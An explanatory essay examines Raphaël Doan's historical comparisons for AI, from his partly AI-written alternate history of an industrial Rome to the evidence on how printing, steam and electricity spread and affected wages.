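# Raphaël Doan's historical comparisons for the AI transition

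## Who Raphaël Doan is and how he uses history to think about AI

Raphaël Doan is a French essayist and senior civil servant who writes about antiquity, technology and artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as a classicist, and much of his work compares the ancient world with the present. His book *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* ("If Rome Had Not Fallen", 2023) imagines an industrial revolution under the Roman emperors. He produced part of the book with a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text on request.

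Politicians and economists often compare AI to the steam engine or electricity, usually to predict things like how fast it will spread or whose work it will disrupt. Doan is unusual because he specializes in a society that never industrialized, and because he uses AI to study history at least as often as he uses history to study AI.

### Training, offices and books

According to Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a think tank that has published his work, Doan studied at the École Normale Supérieure, one of France's most selective schools, and the École Nationale d'Administration, which trained the country's senior officials. His degree is in classical literature. He has also served as first deputy mayor of Le Pecq, a town west of Paris, according to the author's note in *Technoclassicisme*, Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter.

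His earlier books include *Quand Rome inventait le populisme* ("When Rome Invented Populism", 2019), *Le Rêve de l'assimilation* ("The Dream of Assimilation", 2021) and *Le Siècle d'Auguste*, on the age of the first Roman emperor. In *Using AI to tell history* (2025), an interview with the Paris architecture practice PCA-STREAM, Doan describes the books he wrote before taking up AI as traditional history. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, changed his direction. He recalls that it was the first time something other than a human being could generate text, and he thought it would be fun to make a book with it.

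### His work on AI, from 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 Doan founded Vestigia with Arthur Chevallier and Baptiste Roger-Lacan. PCA-STREAM's short profile *Raphaël Doan* describes Vestigia as a laboratory that explores how new technologies, above all AI, might renew the way people discover history. Doan has described two projects in this spirit. One is a series of simulations of Roman or medieval life, built with video-game technology and modelled on flight simulators, whose only purpose is to come as close as possible to a time machine. AI speeds up parts of the production but isn't central to it.

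The other project was a model trained on Napoleon's speeches to imitate him. Doan found that it reproduced Napoleon's style better than his thinking. If users asked about smoothies or the footballer Kylian Mbappé, its replies would return to Austerlitz or Waterloo. Doan adds that if he built it again, he would have the model search biographies and historical texts before each reply.

*Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* followed in May 2023 and was promoted as "the first history book written and illustrated with artificial intelligence". It is a work of counterfactual history, or uchronia, an account of what might have happened if one past event had gone differently.

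In February 2024 Doan discussed AI on *Le Nouvel Esprit Public*, a French public affairs podcast. Sometime before January 2025 he also appeared before the Senate's foresight delegation, a group of senators who study long-term questions. By his account, the session introduced what language models could mean for public action, and he had to demonstrate the models to the senators, most of whom did not use them at all.

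The PCA-STREAM interview came out on 30 January 2025, shortly before France hosted an international summit on AI. It is mainly about AI as a research tool, and Doan says its benefits depend on the period a historian studies. Someone who works on the Second World War may have too many archives, and can save a great deal of labour by searching by meaning, which finds relevant passages even when they don't contain the keyword. Ancient historians have few sources, so they gain most when AI makes a lost text readable. Doan's example is the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition launched by the American entrepreneur Nat Friedman, in which entrants used three-dimensional scans to read papyrus rolls charred at Herculaneum by the eruption of Vesuvius. They recovered writing by a minor Epicurean philosopher. Doan also cites the medieval archives of Notre-Dame de Paris, where automatic transcription can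 do in hours or days what might have taken doctoral students years. He expects AI to add to the historian's existing tools without replacing any of them.

Groupe d'études géopolitiques also lists under his name a policy paper, *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, on how Europe could pay for AI infrastructure.

Doan's newsletter, *Technoclassicisme*, is free to read on Substack. According to its own description, it offers reflections on technology, on classicism and letters, or on both, and Reletter counts 29 issues. "Polymarket sous Louis XV", whose title refers to a present-day website where people bet on events, begins with a bet two friends made in April 1769 on whether Madame du Barry, the king's new favourite, would be presented at court that day. "Les plus grands geeks de l'histoire" starts from drawings that the painter Jacques-Louis David made in 1794, when the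 revolutionary Convention wanted a new costume for every public office. Both issues start from a small documented episode rather than a general law of technological change. Another issue, the first part of an essay on the year 2075, touches on how people in the eighteenth century pictured the future.

In *Et l'IA créa*, an essay on AI and artistic creation published in the magazine *Causeur* in August 2026, Doan (2026) discusses the claim that AI is only frozen knowledge.

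Much of this work is about what AI can do for historians or for the state. A smaller part makes historical comparisons meant to teach something about AI.

### The parts of a historical analogy

A historical analogy is an argument that because AI resembles a past case in some respects, it will resemble it in others. It has three parts. The source case is the past episode, the resemblance is a feature that AI shares with it, and the inference is the conclusion that AI will share a further feature as well. Critics of an analogy look for a relevant difference between AI and the source case. Any two episodes differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't weaken the argument. A difference is relevant when it bears on the reason for expecting the inferred feature to recur.

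French tax collection offers a compact example, from a Senate report that has nothing to do with Doan. Rambaud and Vermeillet (2024), in *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude*, examined the use of AI in the tax and social-security administrations. They recall that the public finances directorate lost 30,000 jobs in fifteen years, a quarter of its staff, while it moved to online declarations, pre-filled returns and the deduction of tax at source. From this they argue towards AI. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

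1. Source case: digital technology transformed the tax administration early and deeply.
2. Resemblance: it did so because the administration's work consists of processing information, and AI processes information too.
3. Inference: the same administration will be among the first that AI transforms.
4. Relevant difference: the earlier software handled figures and standardized data, whereas generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) can handle letters, case law and internal notes, which make up most of what the staff deal with every day.

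The inference in step 3 still holds despite this difference, which if anything strengthens it. But the difference undercuts a more specific forecast, that AI will also remove about a quarter of the posts. The old figure came from automating one kind of work, and AI reaches another kind, so the loss could be much larger or much smaller. The two senators do not apply the old figure to AI. They write that the stakes are different this time and that the difference supports a reasonable optimism. Also, if budget policy explains some of the 30,000 lost jobs, then digital technology explains fewer of them, and the earlier case gives less reason to expect large losses from AI.

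Some historical comparisons already state the relevant difference between past and present. Anne Alombert, in La Vie des idées (2025), calls the present change a new industrial revolution that automates intellectual work as well as manual work. Anyone who finds the old industrial revolution reassuring, on the ground that people who lost manual work to machines could move into mental work, has to account for this difference.

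Many comparisons rest on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Christine Lavarde, who chaired the Senate delegation, uses the idea in her foreword to the same report, where she places AI beside the steam engine, electricity and the internet as something that could change how people live and work in every field. She then adds that public-sector experiments remained few and cautious, which is a point about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its invention to ordinary use. In April 2024 Rambaud and Vermeillet could find only two projects in these administrations that used deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. One looked for undeclared swimming pools and the other for drugs sent by post. A technology can therefore deserve the comparison with electricity for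 how widely it will eventually be used, but the comparison doesn't show how soon that will happen. People who argue from general-purpose technologies often treat evidence of reach as evidence of speed, but each needs its own evidence.

### Predicting from the past and asking questions of it

Someone can use a source case such as steam power to predict AI's effects only if whatever produced the outcome then is at work again and no relevant difference blocks it. A looser resemblance is enough to raise a question that nobody had thought to ask about AI, or to show that an outcome everyone takes for granted depended on particular conditions. But raising a question doesn't establish when something will happen or how likely it is, and the person asking can hardly turn out to be wrong.

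Doan uses history mostly to ask questions, as his defence of counterfactual history in the PCA-STREAM interview shows most clearly. He observes that historians explaining why the First World War broke out always implicitly ask "could it not have broken out?" His reasoning is sound, because saying that one event caused another normally implies that without the first, the second would not have happened, or at least not then and in that way. Historians who name causes are therefore already making claims about a history that never took place, and a uchronia (an alternate history) writes out such claims so that readers can argue with them. Doan calls the genre a kind of permanent mirror of what historians do. He also says that he wanted the Rome book to record the state of the technology at the time and to serve as a "springboard for reflection for the future", which does not commit him to a forecast.

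His forecasts are consistent with this, because he does not derive them from past cases. In the interview he expects language models to become reliable enough for serious use once engineers combine them with other kinds of software, and he admits that this is "a matter of intuition at this point". He expects public bodies to adopt them widely but slowly, because large organizations are always slow. He is generalizing from experience, perhaps his own, and cites no episode to support the claim. He is also willing to drop a comparison that fails, as when he likens law to an algorithm and then withdraws the comparison because law is too vague and reality too varied for mechanical application.

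The European financing paper is an exception. Its summary opens by classing AI with electricity and the internet as critical infrastructure, and the next sentence is a forecast for 2030. Here the comparison helps make the case for large, coordinated investment, which is much closer to prediction than anything in the interview, probably because a policy paper has to recommend something.

Doan says his first reason for choosing counterfactual history for the Rome book was practical. The language models of the time made things up, which is a serious defect in a tool for writing history but did no harm in a book about events that never happened.

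## What if Rome had industrialized

*Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* starts from a real machine, the aeolipile, which Hero of Alexandria described in the first century AD. A fire heats water in a closed cauldron, and the steam rises through a pipe into a hollow metal sphere mounted on pivots. The steam escapes through two bent nozzles on opposite sides of the sphere, and the jets spin it, much as water turns a lawn sprinkler. Hero did not put the device to practical use. In the PCA-STREAM interview, Doan calls it a somewhat gimmicky prototype of a steam engine, too weak to be of much use.

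In Doan's story, the steam engine is a little more powerful, people realize what they could do with it, and it comes before the emperor Nero, who reigned from 54 to 68 (La Vie des idées, 2017). An industrial revolution then begins in the first century instead of the eighteenth. Juliette Filiol, a teacher-librarian who reviewed the book, says its closing chronology starts with the steam engine in 56 BC, but this is probably a slip for AD 56.

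Médiadix's *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* (2024), a short notice from a library training centre at Paris Nanterre, gives the premise as the Romans inventing the steam engine. That leaves out two of Doan's three changes. Besides strengthening the engine, he supplies the insight and a powerful patron, so even a wholly convincing industrial Rome wouldn't show that the invention alone was enough.

"A little more powerful" also understates the change, because Doan's engine is closer to a new machine than to an improved aeolipile. An aeolipile of any size spins fast with little force and wastes most of its heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, the first to do useful work on a large scale, ran on a different principle. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air drove a piston down into the partial vacuum. This gave the slow, strong stroke that a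 pump needs. The Romans had some of the parts, since Hero described a pump with pistons and cylinders, but they lacked the seventeenth-century experiments which showed that air has weight and can do work.

### Writing with an unreliable model

Made-up facts were harmless in an alternate history, so Doan could choose his model for inventiveness. According to Filiol, he used text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, because its answers were more original than those of ChatGPT, which favoured relevance and coherence. He found that the results depended heavily on the wording of a request, and often improved if he first told the model it was the world's best historian of ancient Rome. For the pictures he used DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

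The first half of each chapter is fiction, written mostly by the model. The second is Doan's commentary on Roman history and the history of technology, which contains no machine-written text. He left the fiction fairly raw and admits that its style is not the most pleasant to read. Separating the two addresses the problem of reliability, because readers always know which half may be unreliable.

Doan still shaped the fiction. He concedes that an author puts something of himself into the text by choosing what to ask for and what to keep. He chose mainly by plausibility, since some of the model's ideas could have happened and others could not. The result is more like a series of suggestions selected by a classicist than a simulation of Rome, and his selection probably explains much of why any development in the story seems believable.

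### From the steam engine to "Romulus"

Filiol summarizes each of the book's four parts. In the first, Nero adopts the steam engine, and the model produces a senator's letter, as well as a passage and a poem in the style of the novelist Petronius and of Martial, respectively. Electricity follows, along with a magnate who reminds Filiol of Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In the second part, a Roman engineer invents the combustion engine. Transport, entertainment and the position of women change, a social network called *agoraskopia* appears, and Romans begin to worship a goddess named Technè.

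The third part moves from slaves to robots and then to computers. The first computer is the *abacus mechanicus*, and a later one, the *tabula calculans*, is a pocket device with a touch screen. In the last part, Latin becomes a universal language, Rome deals with the Chinese empire, and an impostor is involved in a world war. The chronology ends in AD 510 with "Romulus", the first self-aware AI.

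Filiol read the book in less than a day and found it dizzying. Médiadix liked the images best, particularly the Colosseum under electric light and the fake museum pieces of Romans with smartphones. Its review is more critical of the text, saying that the model weighs the good and bad effects of each new technology like a pupil writing a school essay, and that the story grows tiresome halfway through because little connects one invention to the next. This is also a problem for the history, because a list of inventions leaves out why anyone bought them, who paid, and what had to exist first, which are the questions historians of industrialization argue about.

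### Would a working engine have led to the nineteenth century?

Doan noticed a related flaw himself. The model tended to stick to what really happened in the nineteenth century, so the industrial revolution often overshadowed the Roman part. He largely excuses this, partly because mixing the two periods is hard. He also wonders whether the outcome would have been so different. He asks whether a working steam engine in Rome would not lead immediately to railways, which would speed up communication and might bring political changes like those Europe went through much later.

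This reply comes close to technological determinism, the view that a technology fixes its own social consequences, though how close depends on the step. Doan states the first step, from engine to railway, most strongly, but the British record does not support "immediately". Newcomen's engine was pumping water in 1712, but Richard Trevithick's locomotive did not run until 1804, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. In between, engineers had to make engines small and strong enough to move themselves, and ironmasters had to make iron cheap. Roman engines might likewise have stayed at the mines for a century, or never led to railways at all.

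The second step is much safer, because railways carry people and letters faster than horses wherever they are built. The third is the weakest, and Doan says only "maybe" here. Britain and Russia both built railways in the nineteenth century, but Britain widened the vote while the tsars kept their autocracy into the twentieth. A Roman emperor with railways might have just moved his legions faster. So Doan assumes at the start of the chain that technology determines its consequences, but has largely dropped that assumption by the end.

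There is a further difficulty, which has to do with evidence. If an industrial Rome really would have come to resemble Victorian Britain, a good model would write a Rome that resembles Victorian Britain. But a model that had merely absorbed thousands of texts about the nineteenth century would write the same thing. The drift therefore can't support Doan's reply, and he doesn't claim that it does. He asks whether anyone can blame the AI for failing to produce something that does not exist, which is fair to the model. It also means that nobody has a second, independent industrial revolution to check the story against, since later industrial countries could all copy Britain. (In *Et l'IA créa*, Doan has since taken up the larger question of whether models can create.)

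Human authors, like language models, tend to make an industrialized Rome look a lot like the modern world. Quillette's *What Have the Romans Ever Done for Us?* (2018) discusses Helen Dale's novel *Kingdom of the Wicked*, set in an industrialized Roman world in AD 31. Pontius Pilate comes home from the office, turns on the television and orders a pizza, which a Greek boy delivers by motorbike. Dale may well have wanted the familiarity for effect.

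### Why Rome did not industrialize

Whether an engine would have changed Rome depends on what had kept Rome from industrializing. For a long time the standard answer was Moses Finley's. In *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965), Finley argued that the ancient world added little to its stock of techniques and was slow to use what it had. Rich Romans wanted land and standing, and hardly thought of investing to raise output. Slaves and other dependent workers did the labour. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, a journal article on ancient automata, groups Finley with Marc Bloch and Jean-Pierre Vernant as defenders of a social explanation, in which slave labour made labour-saving inventions unnecessary and unprofitable.

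If Finley is right, Doan's engine would find no buyers, and its adoption would depend on the scene at Nero's court. An anecdote in Suetonius suggests how such a scene could go. An engineer offered Vespasian, who became emperor the year after Nero's death, a cheap way of moving heavy columns. Vespasian rewarded him but declined to use the device, saying that he had to be able to feed the common people. A single story written down decades later is weak evidence of how the empire treated machines, but it does show that a Roman author found it believable for an emperor to admire a machine and leave it unused.

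Kevin Greene answered Finley in 2000 with an article whose title, *Technological Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*, echoes Finley's. Finley had relied heavily on ancient authors, who seldom wrote about workshops. Greene used archaeological evidence that useful techniques spread widely through the empire, and he objected to judging Rome by its failure to have an industrial revolution. Andrew Wilson's *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* (2002) added evidence of larger machines. The Romans used water-mills far more than Finley's generation believed. At Barbegal, near Arles, sixteen water-wheels drove a single flour-milling complex. In the gold mines of Spain, engineers used water from large aqueducts to wash away whole hillsides.

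These replies seriously weaken the idea that Romans would have ignored a useful engine, since they bought machines even while they owned slaves. But the same evidence also counts against the idea that a machine transforms the society that adopts it, because the Romans adopted powerful machines and did not industrialize. On Greene's and Wilson's evidence, a steam engine would probably have spread to the places where it was profitable, as the water-mill did, and might have spread no further.

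An essay in Reaction reaches a similar position by looking at economic growth. It cites the historian Willem Jongman's evidence that coal production, pollution, building and meat-eating all rose in the Roman period, a boom it calls a "growth efflorescence", Jack Goldstone's term. But even at its height under Marcus Aurelius, the empire does not seem to have been close to modern growth. It had no culture of invention, no large body of skilled machine builders, and no sign of the labour shortage that might have made labour-saving machines attractive. The lack of machine builders is a particular problem for Doan's premise, because even if one gifted man in Alexandria made an engine, an industry would need people who could repair, copy and improve it.

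Robert Allen gives the most exact explanation of the last of those three absences. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that industrialization began in Britain because British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap. A firm gains from a machine only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of buying, fuelling and maintaining it. To illustrate Allen's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose an engine does the work of ten labourers and costs 60 coins a week to run, including interest on its price. If a labourer earns 8 coins a week, the owner saves 20 coins a week. If a labourer earns 5, the owner loses 10. But if cheap coal cuts the running cost to 40, the engine saves money even at the lower wage. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Decades of use there gave engineers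 a reason to improve it, until it became profitable elsewhere too.

Allen's *How Prosperous Were the Romans?* (2009) uses the emperor Diocletian's price edict of 301 to compare a Roman labourer's pay with the cost of a minimal basket of goods. Labourers could afford little more than that basket, which put them near workers in eighteenth-century southern Europe and Asia and well below those in London or Amsterdam. The comparison is only a rough guide to Nero's time, because the edict set maximum prices and came more than two centuries later. If it roughly holds, most Roman owners who bought a steam engine would have lost money on it.

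Some Roman mine operators may have had a use for a pumping engine. At Rio Tinto in Spain, for instance, deep workings were drained with large wheels that men turned by treading. But the coal that Romans are best known for burning was in Britain, which they only began to conquer in AD 43, so an engine in Spain might have had to run on wood.

Allen's account also has critics. Judy Stephenson has argued that historians overstated the pay of London building workers, because contractors kept part of the recorded rate. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to the spread of scientific and practical knowledge, which is closer to the *Reaction* essay's view that Rome lacked a culture of invention. This dispute matters less for Doan's question, because a single engine in Nero's palace would not have given Rome either high wages or trained mechanics.

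Walter Scheidel's view conflicts most with Doan's title. Writing in Rorotoko, Scheidel notes that historians still argue fiercely over whether modern growth began in Western Europe because of institutions, colonial exploitation, a culture of knowledge or something else. His own answer, according to the publisher's summary of *Escape from Rome* on Goodreads, is that the empire's collapse cleared the way. He thinks competing European states could achieve growth that a single empire could not. Doan's industrial revolution begins because one emperor approves it. If Scheidel is right, that dependence is a weakness, since the next emperor could withdraw approval and inventors would have no rival ruler to turn to.

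### Slaves, automata and work

Filiol reports that Doan's commentary on the first part of the story stresses the priority Romans gave to theory over practical application in science and technology. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* rejects this old explanation as specious. It questions whether the idea would have meant much to a farmer in fourth-century Corinth, and the evidence doesn't support it even for the educated classes. The mills and mines that Wilson describes also count against it, because they show that plenty of Romans built machines, even if educated Romans may have looked down on mechanics.

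In the third part of the fiction, Romans build automata to replace their slaves, because the machines work more efficiently and do not revolt. Aristotle had already imagined tools that work by themselves on command, such as a shuttle that weaves on its own, and said in the *Politics* that masters would then have no need of slaves. The article on Greek robots argues that he meant this as a real possibility. Athenians could picture a robot because they already had a similar model in the slave, whom Aristotle called a piece of property with a soul. The article also concludes that a slave economy will never invent a technology that overthrows it.

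That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. A slave-owner pays no wages, but he has bought his slaves and must feed them, and he can sell them if a machine does their work for less. By Allen's calculation, slavery therefore discourages machines only to the extent that it keeps labour cheap. Nineteenth-century Cuban planters ran steam-powered sugar mills with slave labour. The model's story is believable on this point, since owners who replace slaves with automata keep both their estates and their power. It is less clear what happens to the slaves they no longer need, who may or may not be freed. Filiol says this part leads Doan to re-examine robotization and our relation to work, but she reports no prediction from him about either.

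### Whether Doan draws a lesson for AI

In the interview, Doan says he finds it interesting to study the consequences for Roman society "by drawing a parallel between our society and the Roman Empire". According to Filiol, Doan's second preface discusses technology's effects on present-day life, including its speed and its filter bubbles, and the commentary moves between the two periods. In one passage, Doan replaces the Greek words in Latin texts with English ones so that French readers can hear how snobbish some Roman authors sounded. He does not use these comparisons to argue that AI will spread or disrupt work as steam did in his imaginary Rome. The financing paper for Groupe d'études géopolitiques does argue from earlier technologies, but Rome is not among its comparisons.

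The parallels with AI in Filiol's review are her own. She compares the split between supporters and opponents of each Roman invention to the debate over AI, and the impostor in the final war to deepfakes. The electricity magnate reminds her of the danger of a few people controlling a technology. These are reasonable worries, but a model trained on text from the age of Gates and Musk generated the magnate, so his resemblance to the two men is poor evidence of what industrial technology does to a society.

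## What printing, steam and electricity suggest about speed, winners and losers

Doan bases a forecast on industrial history, though he draws none from his imaginary Rome. In *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) compare AI with coal, electricity and the internet. Antoine Levy is an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Victor Storchan formerly led AI research at Mozilla AI. All three expect access to computing power to become as critical to production as access to coal was in the Industrial Revolution. They predict that countries short of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, will miss most of the productivity gains.

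In their summary, they forecast that AI will augment or automate the majority of cognitive, industrial and administrative tasks by 2030. Later in the text, they write only of "routine cognitive tasks", such as translation and programming, and of the economy of 2030–2035. The second version is easier to defend. Both depend heavily on the word "augment". A clerk who asks a language model to tidy a letter has augmented a task, so the forecast could come true even if nearly everyone kept the same job.

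They also write that the Industrial Revolution took a century to remake Europe and the world, and that AI promises upheaval on a comparable scale in a much shorter time. They take the size of the change from the Industrial Revolution but not its speed, and they give no separate argument for the faster pace. The closest they come is an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year.

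### Text, law and slow offices

In the PCA-STREAM interview, eleven days before the paper came out, Doan described a slower transition. He argues there that language models suit the state because much of administrative work is creating, analysing and modifying text. He thinks good models may one day practise legistics, the craft of drafting laws and decrees, which the École Nationale d'Administration taught. They could also make the law easier for citizens to understand. But he expects "enormous inertia", especially in public bodies. This is hard to reconcile with the 2030 forecast for administrative tasks, unless "augmented" refers to only a very small change.

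Doan also argues that law doesn't need the rigour of nuclear physics, since magistrates and lawyers often make mistakes and courts read the same law differently. This treats two different kinds of failure as one. When courts disagree, a higher court can review the reasons each gave, but a precedent invented by a model is no real reason for a decision, and a citizen without a lawyer may never notice it. *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* raises the questions of who takes the decision, on what grounds, and with what means of appeal. An administration that waits until it can answer them has a good reason to be slow, and this probably explains some of the inertia Doan describes.

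### Paying for Europe's computing power

Doan and his co-authors want Europe to hold 16% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, in line with its weight in the world economy. They estimated its share at 4–5% when they wrote. They measure capacity by the electricity it draws, and set the target at 20 gigawatts (GW), at an estimated cost of €500–700 billion. France would need 5–6 GW by 2028, about a tenth of American capacity. The version on the Groupe d'études géopolitiques website gives the cost of the French target as €200–250 billion in the summary and €250–300 billion in the body. At the co-authors' own price of €40–50 billion per gigawatt for the newest chips, Europe's 20 GW would cost €800 billion to €1 trillion, so their €500–700 billion estimate holds only if prices fall or much of the capacity uses older, cheaper chips.

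The public share of the money would come from joint European borrowing. Governments would redirect unspent money from NextGenerationEU, the pandemic recovery fund, and issue new bonds for computing clusters and power generation. To attract private money, Doan and colleagues would adjust the rules that require insurers (Solvency II) and banks (Basel III) to hold capital against risky investments. If regulators counted AI infrastructure as less risky, these firms would need to hold less capital for each euro invested, and more life-insurance and retirement savings could go into it. Households could invest unlimited amounts in dedicated AI funds, with tax advantages. Companies would get research tax credits under the same rules across the EU and could write off spending on data faster.

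Money alone would not be enough, because a data centre takes at least five years to set up in France. So they also want faster permits and priority access to nuclear electricity.

A lower capital requirement makes an investment cheaper to hold but no safer. To doubts about Stargate, the $500 billion American computing project, they reply that the dot-com crash did not stop cloud companies from emerging. That is fair but incomplete, because investors can still lose their money. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, although the lines that shareholders had paid for remained. GPUs also become outdated quickly, whereas track lasts for decades. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, as they say it did from 2006 to 2021, a chip bought today will compete in four years with chips that do four times as much for the same money. European savers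 could lose heavily on an AI fund even if Europe got the industry it wanted.

By June 2026 France and Ireland had become Europe's leading hubs for investment in AI data centres, according to Telos' *AI and the Paris–London rivalry* (2026), though the United States and China remained well ahead. Irish data centres were already using 22% of the country's electricity. Private pledges have proved less reliable than the paper's plans require. The cloud startup Fluidstack promised €10 billion for a French supercomputing site and then abandoned the project, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*.

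### Coal, presses and the value of being near

Being near coal did matter a great deal. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the populations of European cities nearer to and farther from coalfields, before and after coal-powered technology became available. People might have looked harder for coal near thriving cities, so the two economists also used the location of Carboniferous rock, which formed some 300 million years ago and whose location does not depend on where cities grew. They attribute at least 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal.

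Coal favoured places near the mines because it was heavy and expensive to move. A request to a language model crosses the Atlantic in a fraction of a second for almost nothing, so a firm in Lyon doesn't need a data centre in Lyon. The case for European data centres is therefore mainly political. Doan and his co-authors make that case by pointing to American restrictions on chip exports, which covered parts of Europe. The 1973 oil embargo would be a closer comparison than coal for the danger that a supplier cuts off access, since nineteenth-century France bought much of its coal abroad and still industrialized.

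People who think of AI chiefly as a technology of knowledge more often compare it to printing. The best evidence on which places gained from printing comes from Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Dittmar compared European cities where printers set up presses in the late 1400s with similar cities that had none. Between 1500 and 1600 the cities with presses grew 60% faster, although they had not been growing faster before.

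Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to boom. To address this, Dittmar uses distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented printing with movable type. The method of casting type was a trade secret that spread with the craftsmen who knew it, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get an early press whatever its prospects. Using distance from Mainz gives a similar result. When Dittmar substituted distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so it is less likely that he was only measuring a general advantage of being near the centre of Europe.

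Dittmar measures growth by population, however, and early modern cities grew mostly by attracting migrants, so other towns may have lost some of what the printing cities gained. Part of the local advantage also came from the high cost of shipping books, which doesn't apply to text from a language model. Dittmar's other explanation could apply better to AI. Print shops brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together, and the manuals they printed taught commercial arithmetic. If that explanation is right, a region gains from having many people who know how to use a technology, which is an argument for training people as much as for building data centres.

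Gutenberg did badly out of printing. He lost his equipment to his financier, Johann Fust, in a lawsuit in 1455, and by 1500 Venice was the leading centre of the trade. Copyists also lost work, though gradually. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote a defence of scribes in 1492 and had it printed two years later.

### Did printing cause the Enlightenment?

People who compare AI with printing often have much larger effects than city growth in mind. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* argues that the press led to schools, libraries and scientific breakthroughs, and that AI is at a similar moment. This view of printing is old. *La naissance de l'imprimerie* begins with Victor Hugo's verdict that printing was the greatest event in history and the mother of revolutions.

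Schools and libraries existed long before Gutenberg, so he can't have given rise to them. Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance, gives a better order of events on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In her account, the poet Petrarch, who survived the Black Death, concluded that Europe's rulers were selfish and needed to be raised on the Roman classics. Patrons then paid to hunt for manuscripts, build libraries and educate princes. The princes fought bigger wars than before, but the libraries remained, and printing later made their contents available to far more readers. Palmer also says that European life expectancy fell from 35 to 18 during the Renaissance. A life expectancy of 18 is hard to believe for a whole continent, since Europe's population grew in the sixteenth century, but her order of events doesn't depend on it.

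Timing is also a problem, because about three centuries separate Gutenberg's Bible from the height of the Enlightenment. China and Korea had movable type before Mainz did, and nothing like the Enlightenment followed there. Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printers, booksellers and readers had to establish even the reliability of printed books over generations, against piracy and careless editions. The Enlightenment is difficult to imagine without printing, but printing was not enough to produce it. For AI, the comparison is a reason to ask which institutions would turn abundant text into knowledge, but it is little help in predicting whether an enlightenment is coming.

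### Decades between the machine and the gain

Electricity is the standard example of a new technology whose economic effects were delayed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Toulouse School of Economics' *AI* (2025) identifies this paradox, usually credited to the economist Robert Solow, as the main source of pessimism about new technology. David argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

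This was largely because of the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners who first bought electric motors often just replaced the engine with one, or used several to drive shorter shafts. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. That required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a sound old one to build it.

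Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened. David compared industries and found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. This correlation can't fully separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings and management that came with them, but he argues that the gain needed all three. Manufacturers who were already building new plants gained first. Farm families waited longest. About nine in ten American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s, and it took federal loans to connect them.

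Steam was slower still. Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at around 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, eighty years or more after James Watt's patent of 1769. This delay fits the "century" in the financing paper quite well and helps explain why people at the time could miss what was happening. In a newsletter issue listed by Reletter, Doan remarks that Étienne-Louis Boullée's architectural drawings of the 1780s are more futuristic than Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel set in the year 2440. Mercier published the novel two years after Watt's patent and filled it with moral and political reforms rather than machines.

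How much of the delay carries over to AI depends on what caused it. Nobody has to wire a building to use a language model, because the computers and networks are already there, which removes years of delay. But work still needs to be reorganized. An office that uses a model to draft letters faster, but still needs the same five people to sign off on each file, has done what the factory owner did when he replaced the steam engine with a motor. Doan attributes inertia to the size of organizations. David's account suggests that small ones also delay, because the old arrangement still works and replacing it costs money now.

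### Sixty years of lagging wages

The economists Cette and Chaney (2025) trace the fear that machines destroy jobs back to a British text of 1772, and recall the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Each time, they write, the fear proved wrong because higher productivity came with much wider consumption. They are right about the total number of jobs, but the evidence on wages is less reassuring.

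Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) measures how British wages grew relative to output during industrialization. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the real wage, meaning what pay could buy, rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the misery of English workers in 1845, about when that period was ending.

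Allen used a model of the whole economy to explain the two phases. New techniques raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so the rate of profit roughly doubled while wages barely changed. Capitalists saved and invested much of their profit. By the time the workers' grandchildren were working, there was enough capital per worker for further progress to raise wages as well.

Historians dispute the size of the gap. Gregory Clark's wage series shows an earlier and stronger rise, and war and rapid population growth also held down living standards in these decades. If Crafts is right that steam mattered so little before 1830, it can't have caused most of the gap. Much of the early machinery ran on water, so Engels' pause is evidence about industrialization in general rather than steam in particular.

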